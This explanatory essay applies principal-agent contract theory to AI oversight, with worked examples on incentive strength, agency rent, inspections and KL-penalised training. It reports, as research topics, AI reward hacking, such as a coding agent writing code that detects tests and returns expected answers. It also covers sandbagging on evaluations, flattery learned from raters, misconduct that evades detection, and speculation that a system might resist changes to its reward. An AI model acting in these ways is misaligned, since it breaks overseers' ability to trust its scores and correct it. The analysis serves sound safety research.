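# Principal-agent models of AI oversight with measurement-based incentives

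## What is the principal-agent problem, and how does AI oversight fit it?

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ from the principal's and whose conduct the principal cannot fully see. Economists have studied it since around 1970, at first in insurance, employment and the running of companies. They mostly treat it as a question about contracts, asking what the agent's reward should depend on and how strongly. Developers and users of AI systems face a similar question because they delegate work they cannot fully check, and they reward or accept whatever does well on the checks they have.

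Suppose a firm uses an AI coding agent to write its software. The firm, as principal, wants programs that work for its customers, including under conditions nobody has thought of yet. How well the programs do this is their true value, which the firm cannot observe when the code arrives. It can observe how many automated tests the code passes, so it rewards the coding agent based on that number, the measured signal s. The incentive strength, beta, is how much the reward rises when s rises by one unit.

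The agent can raise s by working out what the program has to do and writing sound code. This takes effort, which for an AI is roughly the computation spent on reasoning and checking. Each unit of this effort adds v to the true value, and c measures how steeply the cost of effort rises. The agent can also raise s by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers, which is called gaming or, among AI researchers, reward hacking. Sound code and gaming can look identical in the test results. The firm could pay an engineer to read the code. Whatever it spends on reading, auditing or writing better tests is oversight cost, which comes on top of the reward. The firm would need less oversight if the agent had intrinsic motivation, meaning that it put some weight, gamma, on working software whether or not anyone rewarded it. The firm would need no oversight in the first best,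 the hypothetical case in which it sees and dictates every step for free.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists distinguish two gaps in what the principal knows. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means the principal cannot see what the agent does once it has the task. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means the agent already knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as its own ability, when it takes on the task.

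*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates moral hazard with a goldmine. The mine yields gold worth either $2,000 or $500. The chance of the rich find is two thirds if the miner works hard and one third if the miner shirks. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard and so shirks. The owner therefore offers the lowest wage possible, here zero, and expects a profit of $1,000. If the owner instead promises $100 for a rich find and nothing otherwise, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by a third of $100, or about $33. If that makes up for the extra effort, the miner works hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

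The owner never sees the miner's effort. The bonus works because gold is evidence of effort, but the evidence is imperfect, and this costs the owner money. Suppose the effort costs the miner $33. An owner who could watch would pay $33 and keep about $1,467. An owner who pays by results pays $67 on average and cannot recover the difference, because wages cannot go below zero. Economists call this difference agency rent, the amount the agent receives above the minimum needed for it to take part.

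A used-car sale is the standard case of hidden information. The seller knows whether the car is sound, but the buyer does not. A bonus for effort would not help, because the seller has no effort left to make, so the buyer needs an inspection or a warranty. Similarly, an AI developer may not know what a new model can do or what it tends to pursue. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build their theory around an asymmetry: a capable model can fail an evaluation on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak model cannot fake a pass. In their setting, a scheme has to give the agent reason to report its type honestly and then to act as instructed, since the agent could lie first and disobey afterwards.

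Hidden effort and hidden ability are harder to separate in AI than in the examples of miners and cars. A model that sandbags secretly holds back effort so that its overseer underestimates its ability.

### What the economists worked out

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, singles out Jensen and Meckling's 1976 article on managers and owners as the classic among the founding texts. The line of work that matters most for measurement starts with Holmström (1979), who asked in *Moral hazard and observability* when a principal who already pays by results can gain from using further information. His informativeness principle states that an additional signal is worth putting into the contract if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the existing signals carry.

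In Holmström's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, but the machine can also break down because of a part he doesn't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the contract can pay the repairman more when the failure was outside his control, and the owner gets the same effort at lower cost. For the coding agent, a log that shows whether it edited the test files is informative, even if the log is incomplete. The average score of other agents on the same task is also informative. It doesn't directly measure this agent's conduct, but it shows how hard the task was, and so how much of this agent's score to attribute to effort. Running the same tests again on the same code adds no information unless the tests give inconsistent results.

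*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper on the theorem, describes it as the result economists believe to be the most robust in the literature on moral hazard. Holmström proved that even casual supervision has some value when it costs nothing, but the theorem does not give the size of that value, and real supervision is never free. He therefore also considers cheaper arrangements, such as investigating only after a bad result, or at random. An informative signal may also fail to improve the contract if the principal has settled on a simple form in advance. That seems relevant to AI, where developers often set rewards by a fixed formula.

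The 1979 model allows contracts of any shape, and some of the best ones are very odd. In one case that James Mirrlees found, the principal gets almost to the first best by setting a very lenient standard and punishing the agent severely for missing it. Real pay contracts don't look like this, and Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1987. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture on this work (2016), illustrates the argument with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who sees that the target is out of reach or already met does best to push sales into the next month. A flat commission removes this incentive because each additional sale always earns the same. Holmström and Milgrom proved that when the agent works over time and watches the results come in, the best contract is linear under some assumptions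 about the agent's attitude to risk. It pays a base amount plus beta times the signal. The principal then chooses only the slope, beta, by weighing effort against the noise in the signal, sigma squared, and the agent's aversion to risk, r.

So far the agent has supplied only one kind of effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the agent several tasks. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. The model lends support to the opponents. When tasks compete for the agent's attention, the harder some are to measure, the weaker the reward for the others should be. In some cases a fixed wage is best even when part of the job can be measured well. This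 assumes the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Similarly, rewarding the coding agent for passing tests could lead it to neglect security and readability, which the tests don't measure.

This differs from the informativeness principle, under which the principal should use every informative signal, because the agent here has several kinds of effort to divide. Better evidence of effort can only help when there is one kind, but when there are several, a strong reward on an accurate measure also pulls the agent's attention away from everything the measure leaves out.

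A 1992 paper by George Baker examined a related defect, in which a single measure weights activities differently from the way the principal values them. In the simplest version, from Holmström's lecture, the agent has two activities, the principal values only the first, and the measure counts both equally. Raising beta makes the agent do more of each, and the principal pays for both. Holmström's real-world example is Wells Fargo, where branch managers under pressure opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The sham accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and the penalties came to $185 million. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later reduced the quality of a performance measure to two parameters: risk, which is how much chance affects it, and distortion, which is how far it diverges from the goal. The distinction matters for AI because an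 automated test suite gives nearly the same result every time, and so carries very little risk, but can still have large distortion.

### How the idea reached AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) made the connection explicit in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which first circulated in a longer version in 2018. They compared an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, to a contract with gaps. They also carried over the multitask lesson that a developer who concentrates on performance in the measurable task may degrade performance in the unmeasurable one. They thought this could happen whenever the reward diverges from the human purpose and the system is good at obtaining reward, even if the system isn't scheming.

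For some years this remained only an analogy, though a fruitful one. Kolt extended it to AI agents that act on their own, added the law of agency, and cautioned that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work badly on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act faster than people can follow. The formal papers came in quick succession in 2026. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the results of Holmström, Milgrom and Baker to AI alignment. The paper acknowledges that it offers no new economics, and justifies the transfer by arguing that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in AI. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) puts language models into a version of Holmström's team problem, in which each member bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only a share of the joint return. The experiments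 vary that share and test whether effort changes as the theory predicts. Bergemann and colleagues depart furthest from the original contract, since their designer knows neither what the agent prefers nor what it can do.

### Four relationships under one word

People use "oversight" for at least four different arrangements, and the principal and the agent are not the same parties in each.

| Relationship | Principal | Agent | What the principal cannot see | Cheap signal |
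|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model in training | The developer | The model | How the model arrives at its output | Test score or rating |
| User and AI provider | The user | The company that runs the model | Which model does the work | Whether the output runs at all |
| Firm and deployed AI | The firm | The AI agent | The steps between instruction and result | The result and the agent's own report |
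| Firm and human reviewer | The firm | The person who checks the AI's work | How carefully the person looks | Number of items approved or rejected |

In training, the developer sets the reward directly, which makes it easy to confuse the reward with the goal. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate. In its small demonstration, one model, the solver, either attempts a problem or abstains, and a second, the auditor, may flag the answer as wrong. The principal assigns a value of 1.0 to a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 to an error caught, 0.1 to an abstention, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1.0 to a missed error. The order of these values matters more than the exact figures. The two models receive separate training rewards, which another program keeps adjusting to find behaviour that the principal values more.

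Between a user and an AI provider, the agent is a company, and its hidden action can be its choice of which model to run. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, considers a customer who pays for generated code and cannot tell whether the provider used its best model or a cheaper one. Compiling the code costs almost nothing but reveals little, while hiring a skilled programmer to inspect it reveals more but costs money. The paper notes that no provider has officially acknowledged swapping models this way, so for now the concern is that the arrangement permits it. Effort cost needs no reinterpretation in this case because it is the provider's computing bill.

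A firm that uses an AI agent usually plays no part in training it, but does control the agent's instructions, its permissions and how closely it is monitored. Kolt gives the example of telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back or whether it may delegate work to others. The principal can also be an AI system. Rauba and colleagues describe a supervisor model that splits a job among sub-agents, each with its own limited context window (the text a model can process at one time), so the supervisor depends on what the sub-agents include in their reports.

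In the fourth relationship the agent is human, so the economics applies directly. A firm that has an employee approve an AI's output wants errors caught, but it mostly sees only approvals. Careful reading is tiring, and on most days a careless reviewer and a careful one produce the same record. Agarwal and colleagues borrow a point from the economics of law enforcement, that enforcers, like offenders, need incentives. They apply it to their auditor model, and it holds at least as well for the employee.

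## How does the basic model work, and how strong should the incentive be?

The firm that rewards its coding agent for passed tests has to choose beta, the reward per test. Raising beta motivates more work, but it also makes the agent's pay depend more on luck in the test results, and the firm must compensate the agent for that risk. The linear model that Holmström and Milgrom justified in 1987 reduces this choice to a short calculation.

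### The two payoffs

The agent chooses an amount of effort, a, which the principal cannot see. Each unit of effort raises the measured signal by one unit on average, but luck also moves the signal, so s = a + noise. The noise averages zero and has variance sigma squared. The principal pays a fixed salary, w, plus beta for every unit of s. With β, γ and σ² as the symbols for beta, gamma and sigma squared, the payoffs are:

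Agent's payoff = w + βa + γva − ca²/2 − rβ²σ²/2

Principal's payoff = va − w − βa − k

In the agent's payoff, w + βa is average pay and γva is intrinsic motivation. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent with a motive of this kind, which cares about the firm's expected profit but also about a proxy score it can earn from an unauthorised task. The term ca²/2 is effort cost, which rises faster than effort does. With c = 1, it is 12.5 for five units of effort and 50 for ten.

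The last term is the cost of bearing risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, combined normally distributed noise with an exponential utility function, partly to simplify the calculations. Under these assumptions, the agent values an uncertain payment at its average minus r/2 times its variance. Noise in the signal is multiplied by β in the agent's pay, so the variance of pay is β²σ². The risk cost is therefore rβ²σ²/2, which quadruples when β doubles.

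The principal is risk-neutral. It receives v for each unit of effort, pays the agent, and spends k on oversight. A fixed k doesn't affect the best beta, so the examples here set k to zero. They also set gamma to zero, so the agent works only for the reward.

The principal may also value the signal itself. A developer whose customers choose models by benchmark scores gains from a high score regardless of how it was achieved. If only real effort can raise the signal, this benefit adds to v. If the agent can also game the signal, such a principal has less reason to object to the gaming.

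### Solving for the best incentive

The principal has to predict how the agent will respond to a given beta, so the solution starts with the agent. One more unit of effort earns it beta and costs it about c times the effort it is already making. It keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

a = β/c

With beta at 5 and c at 1, the agent makes five units of effort, earns 25 from the signal and bears an effort cost of 12.5, which leaves it 12.5. Four or six units would leave it 12. The salary and the noise affect whether the agent takes the job, but not how hard it works once it has accepted.

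The agent takes the job only if its payoff is at least as good as its alternative, which the examples put at zero. If the contract gave it more than that, the principal could cut the salary without losing any effort. So the principal cuts the salary until the agent's payoff is exactly zero, and keeps whatever remains of the value after effort and risk:

Principal's payoff = va − ca²/2 − rβ²σ²/2

The agent bears the risk, but the principal has to compensate it for doing so. Replacing a with β/c gives vβ/c − β²/(2c) − rβ²σ²/2. This is largest where its slope with respect to beta is zero, that is, where v/c − β/c − rβσ² = 0. Multiplying by c and rearranging gives the best incentive strength:

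β = v/(1 + rcσ²)

The principal's payoff at that beta is v²/(2c(1 + rcσ²)). *Module 4*, Georgiadis's lecture notes on linear contracts, follows the same steps with v = 1, because the principal there keeps the output that the agent's pay depends on.

The following table works this out for v = 10, c = 1 and r = 2.

| Noise (σ²) | Best beta | Effort | True value | Effort cost | Risk cost | Salary | Principal's payoff |
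|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The row without noise shows the first best, the outcome if the principal could dictate effort. The principal would demand ten units, since the tenth is worth 10 and costs the agent about 10, and would keep 50 after compensating the agent. With noise of 0.5 the principal gets half of that, and with noise of 2 it gets a fifth.

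When the measure is poor, the principal does better with a weaker incentive, even though the agent then works less. If the principal kept beta at 10 when the noise is 2, the agent would still make ten units of effort, worth 100 and costing 50, but its risk cost would be 200. The principal would have to cover these costs through the agent's pay and would lose 150 overall. Even with noise of 0.5, a beta of 10 would leave the principal with a net gain of zero. The gains from a stronger incentive shrink as effort approaches the first best, while the risk cost grows with the square of beta, so the best beta is always below v when there is noise and the agent dislikes risk.

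A higher c, meaning a steeper effort cost, lowers beta for a different reason. Holmström points out that 1/c measures how much extra effort the agent makes when beta rises by one. If c is high, the agent hardly responds, so a stronger incentive would expose it to more risk for little extra effort. A strong incentive is worthwhile when the agent can easily do more and the signal is precise. Both conditions seem to hold for a coding agent with a large test suite, which is part of why strong rewards on test scores look attractive. However, the calculation assumes that there is only one kind of effort and that it always produces value.

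### Where agency rents come from

In all three rows of the table the agent ends up with exactly zero, although the principal never sees its effort. Hidden effort costs the principal money, but none of it goes to the agent, so imperfect monitoring gives the agent no rent in the model so far. People who apply this literature to AI risk have disagreed about this. Some expected imperfect monitoring to give AI agents a rent, and others could not see why it would.

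This is because the salary can be negative. The clearest case is an agent that doesn't mind risk (r = 0), for which the formula gives beta = v = 10, whatever the noise. The agent receives the full value of its work, so it makes the first-best effort. Its salary is -50, meaning it pays the principal 50 in advance, and the principal gets the first-best payoff without watching the agent. Holmström describes this arrangement as renting the technology to the agent.

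Many agents can't pay 50 in advance. An employee may not have the money, and an AI system usually owns nothing. Contract theorists call the resulting restriction limited liability, which Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, define as the requirement that no payment to the agent be negative. It is enough here to forbid a negative salary. The principal then does best with a salary of zero, and its payoff is what it keeps on each unit times the number of units, (v − β)β/c. This is largest at

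β = v/2 = 5

The agent exerts five units of effort, which produce 50 in value. It receives 25, of which 12.5 covers its effort cost and 12.5 is agency rent. The principal keeps the other 25.

This rent exists because the principal pays the same rate for every unit of effort. The principal needs a beta of 5 to get the fifth unit, but it then also pays 5 for the first, which costs the agent only about 0.5. If the principal could charge the agent a fee, it would recover the rent that way. Since it can't, it can reduce the rent only by lowering beta, which also reduces effort.

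In the goldmine, the rent came from luck instead, because a miner who shirked still had a one-in-three chance of the bonus. The owner could have removed the rent by charging the miner about $33 upfront, if the miner had the money.

Under limited liability, beta is 5 and the principal's payoff is 25, the same as for the risk-averse agent with noise of 0.5. In both cases the agent's work produces 50 and costs the agent 12.5, which leaves 12.5 that the principal doesn't get. With the risk-averse agent, this 12.5 is a pure loss, since it only makes up for the discomfort of uncertain pay. Under limited liability, the agent keeps it as rent. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, treat these as separate trade-offs, in which stronger incentives mean less efficient risk-sharing in one case and more rent in the other. The difference matters for concerns about AI systems accumulating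 resources, because only a rent gives the agent something to accumulate.

Competition between agents doesn't remove the rent in this model. Suppose a rival offers to work for a beta of 4. The principal turns the offer down because it knows this agent would make only four units of effort, leaving the principal with 24 instead of 25. The rival can't credibly promise to make five units of effort for a beta of 4, because nobody can see the effort. Agency rent differs in this way from a monopolist's profit, which disappears when rivals arrive.

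A deposit works better. If the agent can put up 12.5 in advance, the principal can take the whole rent and raise its own payoff to 37.5, but effort stays at five units. The principal gains from raising beta further only if the deposit is larger, and a deposit of 50 is needed to restore the first best. An AI provider with assets could offer something similar, such as a refund if the work turns out to be bad. A model can't do this itself unless it controls something the principal can take away.

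The rule that the agent should get half the value comes from the quadratic effort cost. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) uses a cost structure closer to that of language models. The agent privately chooses a model and a number of tokens to spend, and quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off towards a ceiling. The agent spends no tokens if its share of the value is below a certain minimum. For a given model, the principal's best share is the square root of that minimum. If the minimum is 16%, the principal should offer 40%. By the paper's formulas, if work at the ceiling would be worth 100, the agent then delivers work worth 60. It receives 24, spends about 15 on tokens and keeps about 9 as rent. Cheaper tokens lower the best share, whereas in the quadratic case the best share is one half regardless of c.

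### What the result depends on

Both formulas assume that pay is linear in the signal. Georgiadis shows that a linear contract is not the best possible contract in this setting. With normal noise, the contract Mirrlees described, which severely punishes the agent for missing a lenient standard, comes closer to the first best. Dütting and colleagues give an example under limited liability. The agent can do nothing, spend 1 to produce an expected reward of 4, or spend 2 to produce an expected reward of 6. The best contract pays 3 if the best outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal with 3.5, compared with 3 under the best linear contract. With ten possible actions, the best contract can earn the principal close to ten times as much as the best linear one, but only if both costs and rewards vary very widely among the actions.

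The argument for linear pay is that it still works when the principal knows little. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains a theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll that shows this for a principal that knows only some of the agent's possible actions. If the agent gets a fixed share of the value, any unforeseen action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. With v at 10 and beta at 5, an unforeseen action that earns the agent another 100 also earns the principal another 100. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) considers a principal that knows the average signal each level of effort produces but nothing else about the noise. Average pay under a linear contract depends only on the average signal, so the principal can predict how an agent indifferent to risk will behave. Zuo proves that no other contract has a better worst case.

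Carroll's guarantee for linear pay is weaker in AI oversight because it requires pay to be a share of what the principal values. Linear pay protects the principal when the agent finds unforeseen ways to produce value, but not when it finds unforeseen ways to raise the measured signal. For example, if the coding agent discovers a new way to game the tests, its reward rises and the firm gains nothing.

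The principal must also be able to commit to its promises. Once the agent has done the work, the principal would be better off not paying, and an agent that foresaw this wouldn't work. The same problem affects audits. In *Contracts with Inspections*, Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024) study a principal that can pay to inspect the agent's work and withhold payment if the agent didn't do what was asked. In one of their examples, rescaled so that success is worth $100, careful work costs the agent $35 and always succeeds, while careless work costs $10 and succeeds half the time. Without inspections, the principal has to promise $50 for success to get careful work, which leaves the agent a rent of $15. If the principal always inspects, at a cost of $10, it only has to promise $35, and the principal's payoff rises from $50 to $55.

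But if the agent has worked carefully because it expected an inspection, the principal can save $10 by skipping the inspection. If the agent expects this, then at a promised $35, careful work earns it nothing after costs and careless work earns it $7.50 on average. It therefore works carelessly, and the principal's payoff falls to $32.50. To prevent this, Ezra and colleagues have the principal commit to its inspections in advance. Committing may be easier for a developer than for an employer because a developer can automate the inspections, although it can also switch them off.

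The model also assumes that the principal knows c. Dütting and colleagues count reliance on exact knowledge of costs and probabilities among the main weaknesses of optimal contracts, since small errors can change the contract a lot. Errors about c cause problems for linear contracts too. For example, the table's contract for noise of 0.5, which has a beta of 5 and no salary, assumes that c = 1. If c is actually 2, the agent would lose 6.25 by accepting, so it refuses. If c is 0.5, the agent makes ten units of effort and keeps 12.5 after its effort and risk costs. This is a rent as well, but it comes from hidden information. The agent would keep it even if the principal could charge a fee, because the principal doesn't know how much to charge.

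*Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) treats the cost per unit of effort as the agent's private information. Sreenivas and Larson instead assume that the agent uses publicly available models whose prices everyone knows. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that resells such models, but less so for a developer that runs its own.

The limited-liability result depends less on knowing the effort cost c. When the agent doesn't mind risk and the salary is zero, an equal split gives the principal v²/(4c), which is half of the first best, v²/(2c), whatever c is. No other fixed share guarantees as large a fraction. Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro proved in 1978 that linear sharing guarantees the largest fraction of the first best when effort cost is quadratic and of unknown size. Holmström connects their result to sharecropping, where landowners and tenants often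 split the harvest equally.

The step from β to a = β/c assumes an agent that knows β, compares its options and picks the best one. Sreenivas and Larson tested their contracts with simple learning algorithms, which try different choices and come to favour those that earn the most reward. They used cost and quality curves fitted to real language models, and the results came close to the theory. But those algorithms are designed to maximise reward, so the experiment shows that an optimising agent could find the predicted behaviour, not whether a language model would.

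Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, write that money can align human workers with a goal, but that how AI agents respond to incentives is less clear and depends on their training. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, starts from much the same model, with hidden effort, a quadratic effort cost and a bonus on top of a base allocation. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. Su concludes that a promised bonus counts as an incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or what it receives, as a larger computing budget does when the agent can spend it.

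## What plays the part of pay and effort when the agent is an AI?

In the basic model, the agent earns a salary and a bonus, dislikes risk and effort, and can turn the job down. A model in training has no salary and cannot refuse. When a developer trains the coding agent on test results, an algorithm uses each score to adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model cannot save or spend the score. Much of the economics still applies, but several terms change their meaning and the payment term drops out.

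### The reward function as a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions with an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write such a contract for a human worker, and developers' reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Contract drafters and developers both fail to foresee some circumstances, and developers then find that a system causes damage the reward function doesn't penalise. Careful drafting and careful engineering are both expensive. Some contract terms are worthless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. Similarly, developers can state some goals but don't know how to teach them, such as writing code that will withstand attacks nobody has invented yet.

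The parties to a contract may deliberately leave gaps and plan to renegotiate once they know more, and developers likewise plan to revise their reward functions. But an employer who wants new terms needs the employee's consent and often has to pay for it, whereas a developer can simply retrain the model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that if a future system could resist changes to its reward, people might have to "buy it out" by giving it an incentive to accept the new one.

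One remedy economists have for incomplete contracts is ownership, because an agent that owns the business bears the consequences of all its choices, including those the contract left out. This remedy is little help to an AI developer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that giving an AI "property rights" would mean giving it a reward that tracks the final value of its work. A developer who could write that reward would have no alignment problem.

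### Does a trained model want its reward?

An employee responds to a bonus because the employee wants money. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training need not produce a comparable desire for reward. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later understand that the button causes reward, but this knowledge doesn't give it a motive to press the button, because training has strengthened its concern with rubbish. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care about it above all.

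Turner's standard for a "reward optimizer" is demanding, because the agent must reliably prefer reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. The argument covers only policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm adjusts behaviour directly without learning a model of the environment. Turner says the essay doesn't analyse training that starts from a language model, which is a large gap because most of the systems in question now start that way. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about rewards and how AI systems pursue them, so it may already produce reasoning about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that, even within Turner's scope, training on many tasks can produce a network that itself learns from feedback as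 it works (meta-learning), and that this inner learner may pursue reward.

Many uses of the principal-agent model don't depend on whether the agent wants reward. A coding agent that games the tests gets a high score and creates the same problem for the firm whether it wants reward, wants to pass tests or just repeats what worked before. The dispute matters more once training stops. An employee whose bonus ends may slack off, but a deployed model has no bonus to lose and carries on with whatever behaviour training strengthened. Beta therefore acts on the training process, and the deployed model's behaviour results from past betas.

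Kolt raises a different objection. Pay for performance works through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Giving it to them could backfire, because an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem. Customer-service agents that misstate company policy in unfamiliar situations, for example, "lack competence, not motivation".

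This is a good objection to promising a deployed model a bonus, but a weaker one to rewards in training. A bonus can only motivate a person to do work they are already able to do, whereas training on a reward can also teach the model to do the task, so it resembles schooling as much as pay. The objection is also weaker for more capable agents. For example, a coding agent that can work out how to fool a test suite may well be able to write the program properly.

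Bergemann and colleagues avoid the question of what a model wants by treating preferences as economists often do, as a compact description of stable choices that makes no claim about the chooser's mind. If a system's choices are consistent enough, its behaviour can be modelled as if it maximised some utility function. As evidence, they cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT models often passed standard consistency tests when allocating resources, and a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, in which larger models chose more consistently between pairs of options. They concede that preferences measured this way can change with the prompt.

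They also offer a literal reading, in which a model's preferences are whatever training has reinforced, and a normative one, in which strong systems should become coherent because rivals could otherwise exploit them. But their best argument may be that if developers retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving, selection favors misconduct that escapes detection. The surviving models can then look strategic even if none of them understands the situation.

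The "as if" reply justifies using the principal-agent model to predict an AI's behaviour in conditions like those already observed. It helps less in new conditions, because a utility function that summarises past choices may not fit future ones. Consistent choices also don't show that the AI favours its training reward rather than something else.

### Rewards that cost the principal nothing

Bergemann and colleagues model an agent that receives its own utility plus a reward, but they do not subtract that reward from the human's payoff. They describe rewards for AI agents as free and unbounded. A developer can multiply every reward by ten without spending anything.

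This removes most of the trade-offs in the basic model. The principal's payoff was va − w − βa − k. Without payments it becomes va − k, minus whatever the agent's computation costs the developer. If this cost equals the old effort cost, the developer can set β equal to v and get the first best at any level of noise. In the earlier example, the first best is worth 50 before oversight costs, while the principal kept 10 with a human agent and noise of 2. The rent under limited liability also disappears, because the developer loses nothing when the agent's reward exceeds its cost.

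A developer can use rewards, which it doesn't have to pay for, to cancel a known bias in the agent. Suppose the agent prefers an action three units higher than the human does, and each side's loss equals the square of the distance from its preferred action. A reward that falls by 6 for each unit increase in the action makes the agent choose exactly what the human wants. An employer could do the same, but would have to adjust an employee's pay. However, the developer rarely knows the size or direction of the bias.

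Strong rewards still have drawbacks, but paying the agent is no longer one of them. One drawback is gaming, since making the reward ten times as large also multiplies what the coding agent gains by fooling the tests. Another is lost capability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that simply maximising the reward makes a language model collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring outputs. The model often loses some of its fluency as well.

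The third cost is evaluation. Setting beta costs nothing, but producing the signal s costs money because somebody has to run the tests, pay the raters or operate the model that does the grading. Noise adds to this cost because the developer needs more scores to teach the same behaviour when the scores are noisier, although the developer doesn't have to compensate the AI for risk.

### Habits as a built-in motive

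Developers often limit the loss of capability by penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model, meaning the model before this training, gives response y, and let p(y) be the probability afterwards. R(y) is the reward, which is beta times the measured signal. Training then maximises

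average of R(y) − τ × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of ln p(y) − ln p₀(y), and both averages are over the trained model's responses. Tau (τ) is the weight on the penalty. Papers on this subject usually call it beta, which is confusing here because a high tau weakens the incentive.

Splitting the divergence into its two parts gives the same objective in another form:

average of [R(y) + τ ln p₀(y)] + τ × entropy

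Entropy is the average of −ln p(y), and it is higher when the model spreads its probability over more responses. In this form, the model behaves like an agent with two motives. One is the reward. The other, worth τ ln p₀(y), is a motive to respond as the base model would have. The entropy term makes the agent vary its responses instead of always giving the best one. The solution is

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/τ), scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

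Suppose the base model gives an honest answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time, and raters give flattery one more unit of reward than honesty. The starting odds favour honesty four to one, so the motive from habit favours it by τ × ln 4.

| τ | Habit's advantage for honesty | Reward's advantage for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 65% |
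| 1 | 1.39 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 1 | 29% |

When tau is 0.5, the reward outweighs habit and most answers become flattering. When tau is 2, flattery rises only from 20% to 29%. The two balance at a tau of about 0.72, where half the answers are flattering.

Only the ratio of reward to tau matters, so doubling beta has the same effect as halving tau. Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect, so a salary has no counterpart here.

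The motive from habit resembles intrinsic motivation (gamma), but gamma is a weight on true value. Habit helps the principal in this example only because the base model is mostly honest. If that model had flattered 80% of the time, the same penalty would have preserved the flattery.

The penalty also resembles an effort cost. For a small change a in the probability of flattery, the cost is close to ca²/2, where c is τ divided by p₀(1 − p₀) and p₀ is the starting probability of 0.2. When τ is 2, c is 12.5. The rule a = β/c, with β equal to the reward gap of 1, then predicts a rise of 8 percentage points to 28%, while the exact answer is 29%. When τ is 0.5, the rule predicts 52% and the exact answer is 65%, so the approximation fails for large changes. The principal chooses the size of this cost, unlike a worker's effort cost.

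Korbak and Perez interpret the same formula without an agent, treating training as a Bayesian update in which the base model supplies the prior beliefs and the reward supplies the evidence. In the example with tau at 0.5, the prior odds are four to one for honesty and the evidence favours flattery by about 7.4 to one, so the updated odds are about 1.85 to one for flattery, or 65%. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), sets out the equivalence in full. Maximising the penalised reward brings the model as close as possible to the updated distribution. Korbak and Perez conclude that reinforcement learning isn't a good framework for this kind of training. The formula is equally true under either interpretation, so it can't settle whether a language model has motives, but an economist can still use it to calculate how the model will respond to a reward by treating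 the model as if it had them.

The formula describes the optimum, and real training may stop well before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared explicit penalties with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance. At the same distance, the penalty produced more measured reward but no more true reward. A penalty can reduce the influence of a flawed signal without correcting its flaws.

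### Rewards that allow for habits

A principal who knows the agent's habits can choose a reward that counteracts them. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then responds. Here the leader chooses the reward function, and the language model responds according to the formula above.

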